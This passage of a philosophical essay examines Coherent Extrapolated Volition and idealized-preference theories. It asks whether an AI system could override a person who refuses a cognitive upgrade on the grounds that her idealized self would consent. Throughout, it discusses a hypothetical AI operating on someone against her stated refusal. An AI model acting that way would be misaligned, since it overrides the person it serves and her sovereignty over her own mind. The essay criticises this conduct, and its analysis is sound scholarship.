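The same clauses can also remove a refusal. Suppose a different Ruth declines the upgrade because surgery terrifies her, and she has long wished she were less fearful. She is in much the same position as Fred. If the system reduces the fear in its model of her, the modeled Ruth accepts the upgrade, and the present Ruth would want the fear left out. Asking the present Ruth first doesn't protect her refusal, because she already disowns the fear behind it.

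But few people who wish they were less fearful want to lose every fear. In Armstrong's examples, people are glad to be afraid of touching fire, may want to lose a fear of flying, and want an amusement park ride to be a little frightening. The system would need to know that Ruth's wish covers her fear of this operation.

Even then, Ruth's case differs from Fred's, because discounting his hatred leads the system to refrain from killing Steve, while discounting her fear gives it a reason to operate on someone who has said no. She may want to overcome her fear herself, just as an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug may still refuse forced treatment. Her wish to do it herself is also a meta-preference, and a system that counts her wish to be braver should count this one too.

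### Why should wishes about wishes win?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the priority these methods give to meta-preferences. In one of his examples, a woman feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't feel it. Idealization usually deletes the sadism and keeps the wish. Carlsmith asks why, since both are just desires she has. More generally, he objects to letting a person's attitudes about procedure determine which of her other attitudes survive.

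*It's Easy Being Free* makes a similar point about theories of free will. A person whose first-order and second-order volitions conflict can revise either. Revising the second-order ones may be more rational, because those arguably respond better to reasons. Ruth, who is terrified, could for example decide that she is a cautious person and stop wishing she were braver.

Carlsmith's objection weakens the case for overriding the terrified Ruth more than it weakens the original Ruth's refusal. To override the terrified Ruth, the system has to put her wish to be braver above her fear. The original Ruth has no such conflict, since she wants an ordinary life and wants to keep wanting it. The opposing desire belongs to a hypothetical successor. If the original Ruth also longed to understand physics better than any unaided human can, honoring her objection to having her desires remade would mean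 overriding something else she wants, and Carlsmith's question would apply to her too.

Carlsmith also worries that if a person's present attitudes determine the procedure, she cannot be mistaken about which procedure to use. She might choose one that locks in her beliefs early, so that she never learns they are false. Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions would help if the correction were readily available, but not if finding it took years of study. Carlsmith also finds problems with the alternatives, including letting an idealized self choose the procedure.

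Even if present meta-preferences come first, they protect only people who have them. Armstrong notes that most people have not thought deeply about how anyone should synthesize their preferences, so designers may have to rely on their own judgment. A woman who says "no, thank you" to the upgrade, and has never wondered whether she wants her desires to stay the same, has refused as clearly as Ruth, but neither clause gives her refusal any extra protection.

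## Does asking what a smarter self would want assume the enhancement?

To find out whether Ruth would accept more intelligence, CEV may consult a model of Ruth that already has it. A company that surveyed only its own customers would have a similar problem if it wanted to know why other people don't buy its product. A critic could put the charge of circularity like this:

1. The system justifies upgrading Ruth by predicting that her idealized self would want the upgrade.
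2. The idealization procedure gives that self more intelligence than any ordinary human has.
3. More intelligence than any ordinary human has is what Ruth refused.
4. So the idealized self is a Ruth who has already had the upgrade.
5. The approval of someone who has already had a change cannot show that a person who refuses it would want it.
6. So the prediction does not justify upgrading Ruth.

Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" cover extra neurons, which supports the second premise. The fifth premise is the doubtful one. A critic could defend it on logical grounds, by arguing that the question already contains its answer. A critic could also argue that enhanced judges are a biased sample, or that an enhanced Ruth has lost the standpoint from which the refusal made sense.

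### "Flongy" and the logical charge

The charge of logical circularity is the weakest, because having an enhancement doesn't entail approving of it. An enhanced Ruth might regret the change and advise the ordinary Ruth to stay as she is. The procedure would be circular only if it chose whose judgment to trust by the answer they gave, for instance by counting a mind as wiser only if it favored enhancement.

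Yudkowsky discusses this kind of circle in reply to a reader who suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better goals than humanity as a whole. He asks how the system would know who is wise, and illustrates the problem with an invented word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." The repeated questioning he proposes for wisdom avoids this circle because it starts with Ruth as she is now, and each round uses only a definition from an earlier round.

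Repeating the question doesn't remove the worry that the judges are biased. If the first round adds neurons, every later judge descends from an enhanced one, and a stable answer may only show that enhanced minds keep agreeing. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how willing the modeled Ruth is to accept the upgrade, and each round of reflection doubles the score's distance from 0.5 until it reaches 0 or 1. If Ruth has learned only that her memories would survive, she starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0, but if she has been given extra neurons, she starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. The rule is invented, but it shows how the same woman can reach opposite stable answers depending on whether the first round enhances her.

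Yudkowsky expects that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. This doesn't bother him as long as humanity ends up somewhere nice to live. Ruth has more reason to care which one it is, because she keeps her present mind at one endpoint and loses it at the other.

### Who is a fair judge of both lives?

In a comment on the essay that crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky gives an example of a biased judge. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather have the system judge possible future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. On this approach, the enhanced Ruth's delight is a fact about one possible future, and the present Ruth's values determine how much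 it matters. Her objection to having her desires remade would count against that future. Yudkowsky concedes that he has mostly moved the difficulty into the unsolved problem of how to build a model that does this.

Consulting only unenhanced people would also bias the sample, because none of them knows what enhancement is like. Mill's test, which gives more weight to judges acquainted with both options, seems to favor the enhanced Ruth because she remembers ordinary life.

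*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects this use of comparative judgments. It argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, and that her preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. If so, neither the enhanced Ruth's low opinion of ordinary life nor the ordinary Ruth's dislike of an enhanced life is much evidence of how good those lives are for someone living them. The system could still compare how satisfied each Ruth is with her own life, but it would need some other way to measure their satisfaction on the same scale.

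### Trying every life in turn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that accounts of well-being that rely on an idealized self acquainted with every option are unworkable. According to the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, much of his argument rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

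If the idealized self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, its memories of the earlier lives change how it experiences the later ones. Sobel later illustrated this problem with first kisses. Someone who has already kissed many people can't experience another kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, after fifty years with an enhanced mind, Ruth couldn't experience an ordinary life as the ordinary Ruth would, because she would know what she was missing.

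The alternative is to erase her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Each life is then fresh while she lives it, but she has to compare them afterwards from a perspective she didn't have in any of them. Sobel doubts that she could evaluate them properly. He also suggests that recovering so many memories at once might drive her insane. The designers could require a sane idealized self, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ruth to speak for her would stay sane.

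An AI might not be able to run either model faithfully. Yudkowsky considers requiring that the simulated people not be sentient, but worries that this could bias or block the extrapolation. A model of Ruth that feels nothing hasn't experienced either life. It may accurately predict what an enhanced Ruth would report, but it lacks the advantage that Mill's test gives to someone who has tried both lives.

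Sobel also objects that there are too many voices. Ruth's outlook changes over time, so idealizing her at 30 and at 60 may produce two selves who disagree. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to trade off their views. The essay answers with a parliament, an idea inspired by Bostrom, in which versions of one person extrapolated from different times and along different paths vote and bargain. No member needs to live every life, so this also avoids the amnesia problem. But the essay acknowledges that members may misjudge lives they haven't led, and that someone has to decide who gets a seat. If 90 of Ruth's 100 representatives are enhanced, the parliament has the same bias as the sample.

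### Better off dead, or better off upgraded

Finally, Sobel worries that the idealized self, used to a far richer existence, might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. She might see ordinary life as most people would see their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She could judge this way because her actual self is so far below her, even if the actual self's life is good in its own right.

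One commenter on the essay replied that the idealized self would recommend raising the person to her own level. The system should be able to do this, since it already had to work out how to produce the idealized self. That answers the worry about death, but Ruth doesn't want this recommendation either. An upgraded self who can't see an ordinary life as worth living is a poor judge of whether Ruth should be allowed to keep living one.

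Yudkowsky traces this bias to people measuring outcomes as gains or losses from their current position. Losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 60 points, an enhanced life is worth 100, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. The ordinary Ruth sees the upgrade as a gain of 40, but the enhanced Ruth sees going back as a loss of 90. Because such evaluations can produce contradictory preferences, Yudkowsky would have the system score the outcomes themselves, which would make the gap 40 points from either side.

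This correction would stop the enhanced Ruth from exaggerating how bad an ordinary life is. But it doesn't show that the lives deserve 60 and 100 points. If the scores come from the enhanced Ruth's values, she may still undervalue living within ordinary limits, even if she does so more consistently.

### Can one mind appreciate both lives?

In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Rosati argues that some pairs of lives can't be appreciated from a single perspective. The Brown Electronic Article Review Service illustrates this with ice cream. Someone choosing between licorice and peach keeps the same tastes whichever she picks, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of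 person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

If Rosati is right, the idealized Ruth faces a dilemma. If she has settled into the enhanced life, she may no longer understand why anyone would value learning slowly or needing other people's help. If she can enter fully into both lives, it is unclear what would make her prefer one, or why that preference would be Ruth's.

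This is the most serious form of the circularity charge, because a better-balanced sample wouldn't fix it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, by Robert Noggle, gives the intuition behind it: the goals used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. (Whether the enhanced Ruth is even the same person is a separate question.)

The reviewer, Kurt Norlin, thinks Rosati shows only that imagining such an advisor leads to difficult problems, not that one is impossible. People also compare experiences they can't have at the same time, such as the tastes of licorice and peach. An enhanced Ruth might remember enough of her old outlook to judge it fairly, as many adults can remember what mattered to them at fifteen. But adults also misremember adolescence, and the gap between Ruth and her enhanced self could be much larger.

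In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full-information accounts against Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. On this view, the idealization includes Ruth's ideal of an ordinary human life along with her other desires, so her advisor at least starts out caring about it, though the extra neurons could change that.

### What the enhanced Ruth would want for Ruth

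Railton's formula asks what the idealized self would want the actual self to want. That matters here because an enhanced Ruth has no use for the upgrade herself. Applied to Ruth:

*The upgrade is good for Ruth if and only if her idealized self, considering Ruth's situation, would want Ruth to want it.*

Asking what an idealized self would want for her actual self focuses her on the right person, but Shemmer points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) that it doesn't tell her what standard to use. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, we learn what John wants but little about what is good for the neighbor. An idealized self may likewise have her own goals for the actual person. Requiring her to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the formula was meant to define.

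The advisor could start with what she wants for herself and adjust it to fit the actual person's limits. In Shemmer's example, an idealized self who has developed a fine palate enjoys expensive wine but doesn't recommend it to his actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer objects that this adjustment also relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being. Ruth's case adds another problem, because the upgrade would change the limits. Railton's formula leaves open whether her advisor should treat Ruth's present mind as fixed, in which case she will recommend things that suit an ordinary mind, or as something to improve, in which case she may recommend whatever suits the enhanced one.

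Shemmer's own solution helps more. He requires that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept the advice, even if only because someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification. He imagines an idealized self who converts to a religion that his information permits but doesn't require him to adopt. The idealized self wants his actual self to convert too, but that alone wouldn't make it reasonable for the actual self to do so. The news that Ruth's memories would survive gives her a reason to drop her false belief. A new love of vast intelligence may be more like the conversion, reasonable for the enhanced Ruth but no reason for the ordinary Ruth to follow her. Shemmer thinks this is the only workable reading of Railton, though he argues that the resulting account doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

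### More information, the same mind

Giving Ruth's model information without making it more intelligent would avoid the circularity more directly. Norlin's review suggests something similar, that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing rather than everything there is to know. The second premise of the circularity charge would then be false.

This would still allow a good deal of extrapolation. The fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky describes don't require extra neurons. Neither does literally thinking faster, which lets the same mind reach the same conclusions sooner. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a simulated Ruth could read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years, or 22,000 books of 100,000 words each. Her opinions might change a great deal, but they would still be those of an unenhanced human mind.

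Her ability to understand is therefore a more serious limit than the amount of reading. Shemmer explains that full-information theories add intellectual capacity because a person may be unable to absorb the facts presented to her. Some of those facts are about experience: a person may have to watch a movie to know how it would affect her. Rosati makes a similar point about someone who freely lists her friends' faults. She can learn that this upsets them, but without empathy she may never grasp how it feels.

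Ruth could understand the risks of the upgrade, how often enhanced people regret it and what they say about their lives. She could believe them when they say that physics has become beautiful in new ways. But she wouldn't know what that beauty is like, and some arguments may be too complex for her to hold in mind even after fifty years of study.

Whether this matters depends on what idealization is for. The philosopher David Enoch challenged its defenders to explain why they use it. It makes sense to correct a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, but if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is less clear why they need correcting. Sobel, who in 2009 still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, answered that the aim of idealization is an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of an option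 isn't really a desire for the option as it is.

Sobel's defense gives a reason to add only what Ruth needs for an accurate forecast. Two philosophers he discusses would add different amounts. Bernard Williams requires only that a person have no false beliefs, which would correct Ruth's mistake about her memories and leave her mind as it is. David Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination, and Ruth may be unable to imagine an enhanced life accurately without an enhanced mind. If so, the information-only method avoids the circularity but gives a poorer forecast.

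A system could run both models and compare their answers:

| Informed Ruth with an ordinary mind | Enhanced Ruth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The refusal rested on missing information or too little thought |
| Accepts | Advises against it | The upgrade has costs that an ordinary mind doesn't foresee |
| Declines | Advises against it | Neither model supports the upgrade |
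| Declines | Accepts | The extra capacity revealed a good reason, or it changed what she values |

When both models accept the upgrade, the circularity charge fails, because a mind without the upgrade has endorsed it. The hard case is when only the enhanced Ruth accepts. She may have understood something important or just acquired different tastes, and we can't tell which from her approval alone. Yudkowsky writes that he could imagine handing the world over to a volition nobody today can understand, "but I would want there to be a comprehensible reason." The enhanced Ruth could meet the same condition by giving a reason that the ordinary Ruth, or someone she has good grounds to trust, can follow.

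## Why should an idealized self decide for the actual person?

Suppose the system has accurately modeled an enhanced Ruth, who accepts the upgrade for a reason that a friend the ordinary Ruth trusts can understand. The ordinary Ruth hears this and still declines. If the system upgrades her anyway, it needs some authority besides being right about what another version of her would say.

A defender might reply that the idealized self is Ruth at her best, so a system that obeys that self gives Ruth what she really wants and isn't acting against her.

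### Berlin's "monstrous impersonation"

Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, attacked an older form of this reply, found in political theories of self-realization. He accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. At most, this means that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as their coercers. But the coercers may go further and claim that these people already want the goal, because a hidden rational self inside them wants it and only that self's wishes count. Once the coercers believe this, they can ignore, bully and even torture people on behalf of those people's "real" selves.

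Berlin calls it "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. He allows that coercing a man for a good he is too blind to see may occasionally benefit him, and may even enlarge his freedom. But he rejects the further claim that the man has unknowingly willed what is happening to him and so isn't being coerced.

A system could therefore override Ruth without impersonating her, as long as it admitted that she had refused and that it was going ahead for her own good, rather than recording her as having agreed. Yudkowsky's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. He distinguishes Fred's decision from Fred's volition, but "volition" ordinarily means an act of will, so "Ruth's volition is to accept" can soon be taken to mean "Ruth accepts".

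A promise not to interfere with Ruth wouldn't protect her if it applied only to her idealized self, because the system could keep that promise while operating on the actual Ruth. Berlin points out that people can distort freedom from interference in this way, by deciding that the self they must leave alone is the "real" one.

### A contract that nobody made

Without the impersonation, the defender has only Ruth's hypothetical consent. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned how much such consent can justify. Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they temporarily knew nothing about their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract is itself a reason to hold a person to its terms, even if she misjudged her own interests when she signed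 it, whereas a hypothetical one adds nothing to the reasons people would have had for signing.

In one of his examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. If someone had proposed before the game that such hands be thrown in, he would certainly have agreed, but this only shows that the rule is fair and sensible, which his opponent could have argued directly.

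Dworkin also imagines someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, and refuses to sell on Wednesday. No court should force the sale because of what he would have accepted on Monday. This example fits Ruth less well than the poker example, because the owner would have agreed out of ignorance, while the idealized Ruth knows more than the actual one. If the upgrade would give Ruth a richer life, the system can tell her so, but adding that her idealized self agrees doesn't give it a second argument.

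Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have consented to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will favored the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. This exception doesn't cover Ruth, who is awake and has already given the system her answer.

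### Needles, faith and salt

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a larger role. He first states the poker problem in a general form, which applies to Ruth like this:

1. The system may upgrade Ruth because her idealized self would consent.
2. Her idealized self would consent because of some underlying reason, such as the value of understanding more.
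3. So the system may upgrade Ruth because of that underlying reason.
4. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the upgrade.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as the third step but denies that the fourth follows. He compares consent to solubility. Several physical structures might make a substance dissolve in water, but a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, an unconscious patient who would accept a transfusion if asked might do so out of fear of death, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in every such case, the consent matters regardless of the reason behind it.

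This defense works best for conditions such as "if she were conscious" or "if she were well informed". It may not work for "if she were rational", because anyone who uses that condition is already asking which reasons are good. Correcting Ruth's belief about her memories gives her information, but making her much more intelligent is closer to making her rational, since the point is to have her respond to better reasons. The system would then have to defend the upgrade by those reasons, which raises the same problem as the poker example.

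Enoch next asks why actual consent matters, to work out when hypothetical consent might replace it. He compares two conscious patients who refuse a lifesaving transfusion, one because needles terrify him and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. He isn't sure whether a doctor may override either of them, but he is confident that overriding the Christian Scientist is worse. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, because we can suppose that both would accept the transfusion if they were fully rational. Hindsight doesn't explain it either, because overriding the Christian Scientist still seems worse even if she would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterward.

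Enoch's explanation is that her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, while the other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, which means roughly that a person can live by her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value when the imagined conditions reveal those commitments and filter out desires she disowns.

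Enoch distinguishes nonalienation from sovereignty, which is having the last say. His daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. Salt is not one of his deep commitments, but if he understands the risk and insists, the decision is his. It doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions, so hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent where sovereignty is at stake.

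Correcting Ruth's false belief about her memories doesn't alienate her from anything, because that belief is not a deep commitment. But her attachment to ordinary human limits may well be as central to her as the Christian Scientist's faith. She also endorses her present desires, which is why she doesn't want them changed. Replacing them through idealization would do the opposite of what Enoch's account requires.

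If Ruth refuses out of fear and wishes she were braver, she is more like the patient who dreads needles. Nonalienation then supports her refusal much less, though sovereignty still supports it. The case for overriding her is also weaker than the doctor's case for overriding the patient, because she is healthy and doesn't need the upgrade to save her life.

Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. The system should therefore ask the idealized Ruth what to do given the actual Ruth's refusal. She might tell it to respect the refusal. If she told it to go ahead, the system would have better evidence of Ruth's deep commitments, but the actual Ruth would still not have given up her sovereignty over the decision.

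### Would the enhanced Ruth be Ruth?

The defender could answer that Ruth doesn't need to hand the decision to someone else, because the actual and idealized Ruths are the same person. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) distinguishes two things this could mean. Numerical identity is the relation that makes someone the same individual over time. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values and her sense of her life story. An adolescent who asks "Who am I?" is usually asking about narrative identity.

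DeGrazia favors a biological account of numerical identity, on which a person continues to exist as long as the same human organism is alive. Ruth would survive the upgrade on this account. He argues that psychological accounts also imply that people would survive mental enhancement, because they would remember their earlier lives and keep most of their intentions and attitudes. But his examples are fairly modest, such as an academic who wants a better memory and less need for sleep, and Ruth's upgrade could change much more.

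Derek Parfit's "Relation R" offers a way to describe such a change. As Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit held that this relation is what matters in a person's concern for her own future. It combines psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or keeping a belief, an intention or a character trait. It is strong if there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections.

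Suppose Ruth normally has 1,000 such links from one day to the next. An overnight upgrade that preserved only 400 would break the chain. If she changed over 20 days and kept 90% of her links each day, the chain would hold, but only about 122 of the original 1,000 links would survive (1,000 × 0.9²⁰). These invented numbers show how Ruth could be continuous with someone she has little direct connection to.

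Counting psychological links also doesn't address Ruth's worry. An upgrade could preserve nearly all her memories but replace the desires she most wants to keep. She might still survive on Parfit's account, but her objection would be correct.

The idealized self is also a model that the system consults before anyone alters Ruth's brain. On DeGrazia's biological account, a computer model isn't Ruth, because it isn't an organism. On a psychological account, too many models may qualify as Ruth. Parfit discusses a person who divides into two people, each related to the original by everything that matters in ordinary survival. Since that relation isn't identity, he concludes that identity can't be what matters. A system could idealize Ruth in ten ways and get ten models that are all closely related to her but give different answers about the upgrade. Their shared origin wouldn't show which one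 should decide for her.

The upgrade would more clearly change Ruth's narrative identity. She thinks of herself as someone who lives within ordinary human limits, and the enhanced Ruth could not think of herself that way. DeGrazia sees nothing inherently wrong with such changes. He thinks many people object to them because they confuse a new self-conception with the destruction of one person and the creation of another. But when he asks what is wrong with changing someone's narrative identity, he adds "assuming she autonomously consents to the change". His argument therefore supports Ruth's freedom to remake herself but does not justify a system remaking her without her consent.

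### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith suspects that a being with full information would need far more memory and mental capacity than any human, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", an idealized version of himself with an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something the ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

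Joe can create this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe, his idealized self, tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe can't, or he may have become an alien whose values happen to have started out as Joe's.

Carlsmith remarks that it may not matter whether galaxy Joe is really him. If idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for a person, those attitudes could belong to someone else who stands in the right relation to that person, perhaps psychological continuity. This seems correct as a point about value. Railton's formula, for example, could use an advisor who is not the person being advised.

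It is less helpful to someone who wants to override Ruth. Many people have authority over others, but that authority usually has a source, such as the document that appoints a trustee or the consent a patient gives a surgeon. If the idealized Ruth is a different person, she may be the best-informed advisor Ruth could have, but the defender can no longer say that Ruth is merely obeying herself, and still has to explain where the advisor's authority comes from.

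An idealized self doesn't seem entitled to decide for Ruth just because it began as her. Carlsmith asks whether a dog's owner, deciding whether to have the dog put down, should consult a galaxy-brained being that used to be the dog. Giving that being much authority seems strange, even though it would know everything about the dog's life. A defender could answer that people, unlike dogs, can want to grow into wiser versions of themselves. Some people do want this and could choose to defer, but Ruth has considered the offer and turned it down.

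Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about himself. He treats his idealized selves as possible advisors and thinks it is up to him how far to trust each one. He finds it easiest to trust a "ghost" version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time but isn't much smarter than he is. Ruth could reasonably accept advice from a ghost like that and still refuse to take orders from a galaxy-sized version of herself.

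### Failing by one's own standards

Deference to an idealized self is easiest to defend when the actual person is about to act against her own aims. Mill argues that a bystander may seize someone starting across an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and he is fit to judge it, Mill permits only a warning.

Weakness of will is another example. Carlsmith describes Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face doing it, but he would want himself to do it if he could step back and think calmly. A rescuer who cut off the hand over his protests would force something terrible on him, but would also save a life he wants to keep.

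In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) extends this kind of argument to mistakes about values. His main example is Mr. R., who is paralyzed from the neck down after falling from a horse and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has full capacity to make decisions. But two years earlier, he had thought about the possibility of such an accident and told his wife that nothing mattered more to him than his family, and that he would always choose to stay alive, however badly he was injured. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgment and recommends keeping him on the ventilator.

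The intern's paternalism is internal because she measures Mr. R.'s decision against his own values; it would be external if she used society's values or hers. Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. His second test is whether the person could come to recognize the standard's authority by deliberating from where they are now. If that would take a blow to the head or some other nonrational conversion, the paternalism is external in this second sense, even if the standard comes from the person's own idealized self.

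This is probably the best argument for deferring to an idealized Ruth, but Ben-Moshe warns that paternalists may project their own values onto the people they claim to understand. He leaves open whether the risks of the practice outweigh its benefits. An intervention should also leave the person able to deliberate. If Mr. R. talks through his situation over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values.

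The argument clearly applies to Ruth's false belief about her memories, which is a bad reason to refuse by her own standards. But there is plenty of time to tell her the truth, so the belief does not give the system an excuse to operate, just as Mill would not excuse a bystander who used force when he could have shouted a warning. The belief might justify a short delay if Ruth were about to make her refusal permanent because of it.

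Idealization could correct Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits only if that attachment conflicts with something else she values. She might have hoped for an upgrade like this one for ten years, then changed her mind the day after a frightening news story. But if she has valued an ordinary life for decades, the same kind of evidence, a long-held preference, supports her refusal.

Internal paternalism offers the least help against Ruth's objection to having her desires remade. Ben-Moshe's ideal self differs only modestly from the current person, having a fuller imagination or more coherent values. If Ruth could accept the enhanced Ruth's standard only after receiving the extra neurons, she couldn't reach it by deliberating as she is now. A defender could say that more intelligence, unlike a blow to the head, improves deliberation, but the system would still have to perform the upgrade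 before Ruth could recognize its authority to do so. Mr. R.'s doctors can keep him on the ventilator for a few months and then ask him again, whereas after an upgrade the system could only ask the enhanced Ruth.

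## Do extrapolation proposals carry their designers' values?

Before a system can ask an idealized Ruth about the upgrade, someone has to decide how to idealize her. The designers might add facts, intelligence, compassion or years of conversation, and each addition could change her answer. Critics object that nobody can choose a list of improvements without relying on values. They also object, more specifically, that the values behind proposals like CEV are transhumanist, meaning that they favor using technology to take people beyond ordinary human limits. Only the first objection would apply to a procedure that made everyone more devout.

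### What is the idealized judge better at?

David Enoch's comparison with a watch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), explains why a list of improvements is hard to defend as neutral. Someone who thinks the upgrade is good or bad for Ruth regardless of what any version of her wants can say that a more intelligent Ruth is more likely to see the truth. A defender of a full-information account can't give that reason, because on that account there is no independent truth for her to see.

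A defender could reply that the theory has absurd implications without idealization, such as that drinking bleach is good for someone who thinks it is water. Enoch considers this reply ad hoc. The absurd implications show that the theory needs a repair, but they don't explain why someone who traces value to desires should accept idealization as the repair. Sobel answers that idealization gives people an accurate picture of their options. That is a better reason to add information and imagination, but not obviously a reason to make Ruth kinder, calmer or more consistent.

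CEV faces the same challenge. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that a single grand theory of morality exists. He would take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and had grown up further with everyone else, and "call it the right answer".

### Three ways to pick a procedure

Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The altruist now considers it brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Anyone who idealizes his values has to decide whether the procedure includes reading the book. Carlsmith considers three ways of making such decisions and finds problems with all of them.

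One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since almost anyone can pursue their aims better with accurate beliefs. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Learning this would save him much wasted effort. Information helps much less when someone wants two incompatible things. It also doesn't determine how much weight to give intuitions versus general principles, or whether to trust calm judgments over passionate ones. Even the order in which someone learns things might matter. Someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, follows her to Delaware and starts spending time with libertarians may end up with different values from someone who has the same experiences in another order.

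Another approach uses the procedure the actual person favors. Carlsmith's earlier objections apply here: it is unclear why her wishes about procedure should outrank her other wishes, and the approach implies that she could never be mistaken about which procedure to use. She may also be torn between procedures. Telling her to choose between them by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to take a vote. Most people have no explicit plan for working out their values, and what they would choose if pressed might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

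The remaining option is to use the procedure that her idealized self would favor, which is circular unless someone has already chosen a way to idealize her. Requiring a procedure to win the approval of the person it produces doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also tries adding more checks, such as having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years while another ten copies review every step. He finds no natural place to stop, since he could also use a hundred copies or a billion years.

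Some conclusions may hold despite this uncertainty. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks, so the choice among those versions doesn't affect that question. The choice matters much more when the versions disagree, as they may well do about Ruth's upgrade.

### Greenie's ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that even a well-chosen procedure can produce several ideal selves with equal authority. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her present desires could lead a fully informed and coherent Greenie to become a marine biologist, a green-technology banker in Brussels, or an eco-terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations.

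Horne raises two objections to favoring the ideal self closest to the actual person. First, closeness needs a measure, and counting her preferences may give a different answer from weighing their strength or how long she has held them. Second, idealization was supposed to correct the actual person, so it is odd to give an ideal self more authority for resembling her uncorrected state.

He then considers letting the ideal selves vote. A ranked vote might favor a moderate option, but the actual Greenie could rarely work out the result. She might also have little motivation to follow it, since the winning votes could rest on contradictory reasons.

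Horne's own solution is for Greenie to follow the ideal self she would choose if she could survey all her possible ideal selves. She should do what that self would want her to do. Horne compares this to choosing a trustee. He sees no problem in leaving the choice to an imperfect person, because every ideal self is already informed and coherent.

Horne's account gives Ruth some control over who speaks for her, and she might choose an informed Ruth who lives an ordinary life. But her control is limited, because the choice is hypothetical and the trustee isn't bound by her present preferences. Like Railton's and Rosati's accounts, Horne's leaves open who may act on the answer. Still, if a system models only one idealized Ruth, its designers have already made the choice that Horne would leave to her.

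CEV could treat disagreement among several idealized Ruths as spread and leave her options open. But like the parliament of selves, it can only detect disagreement among the selves it includes. If they all have extra neurons and accept the upgrade, it will measure very little spread.

### Is CEV transhumanist?

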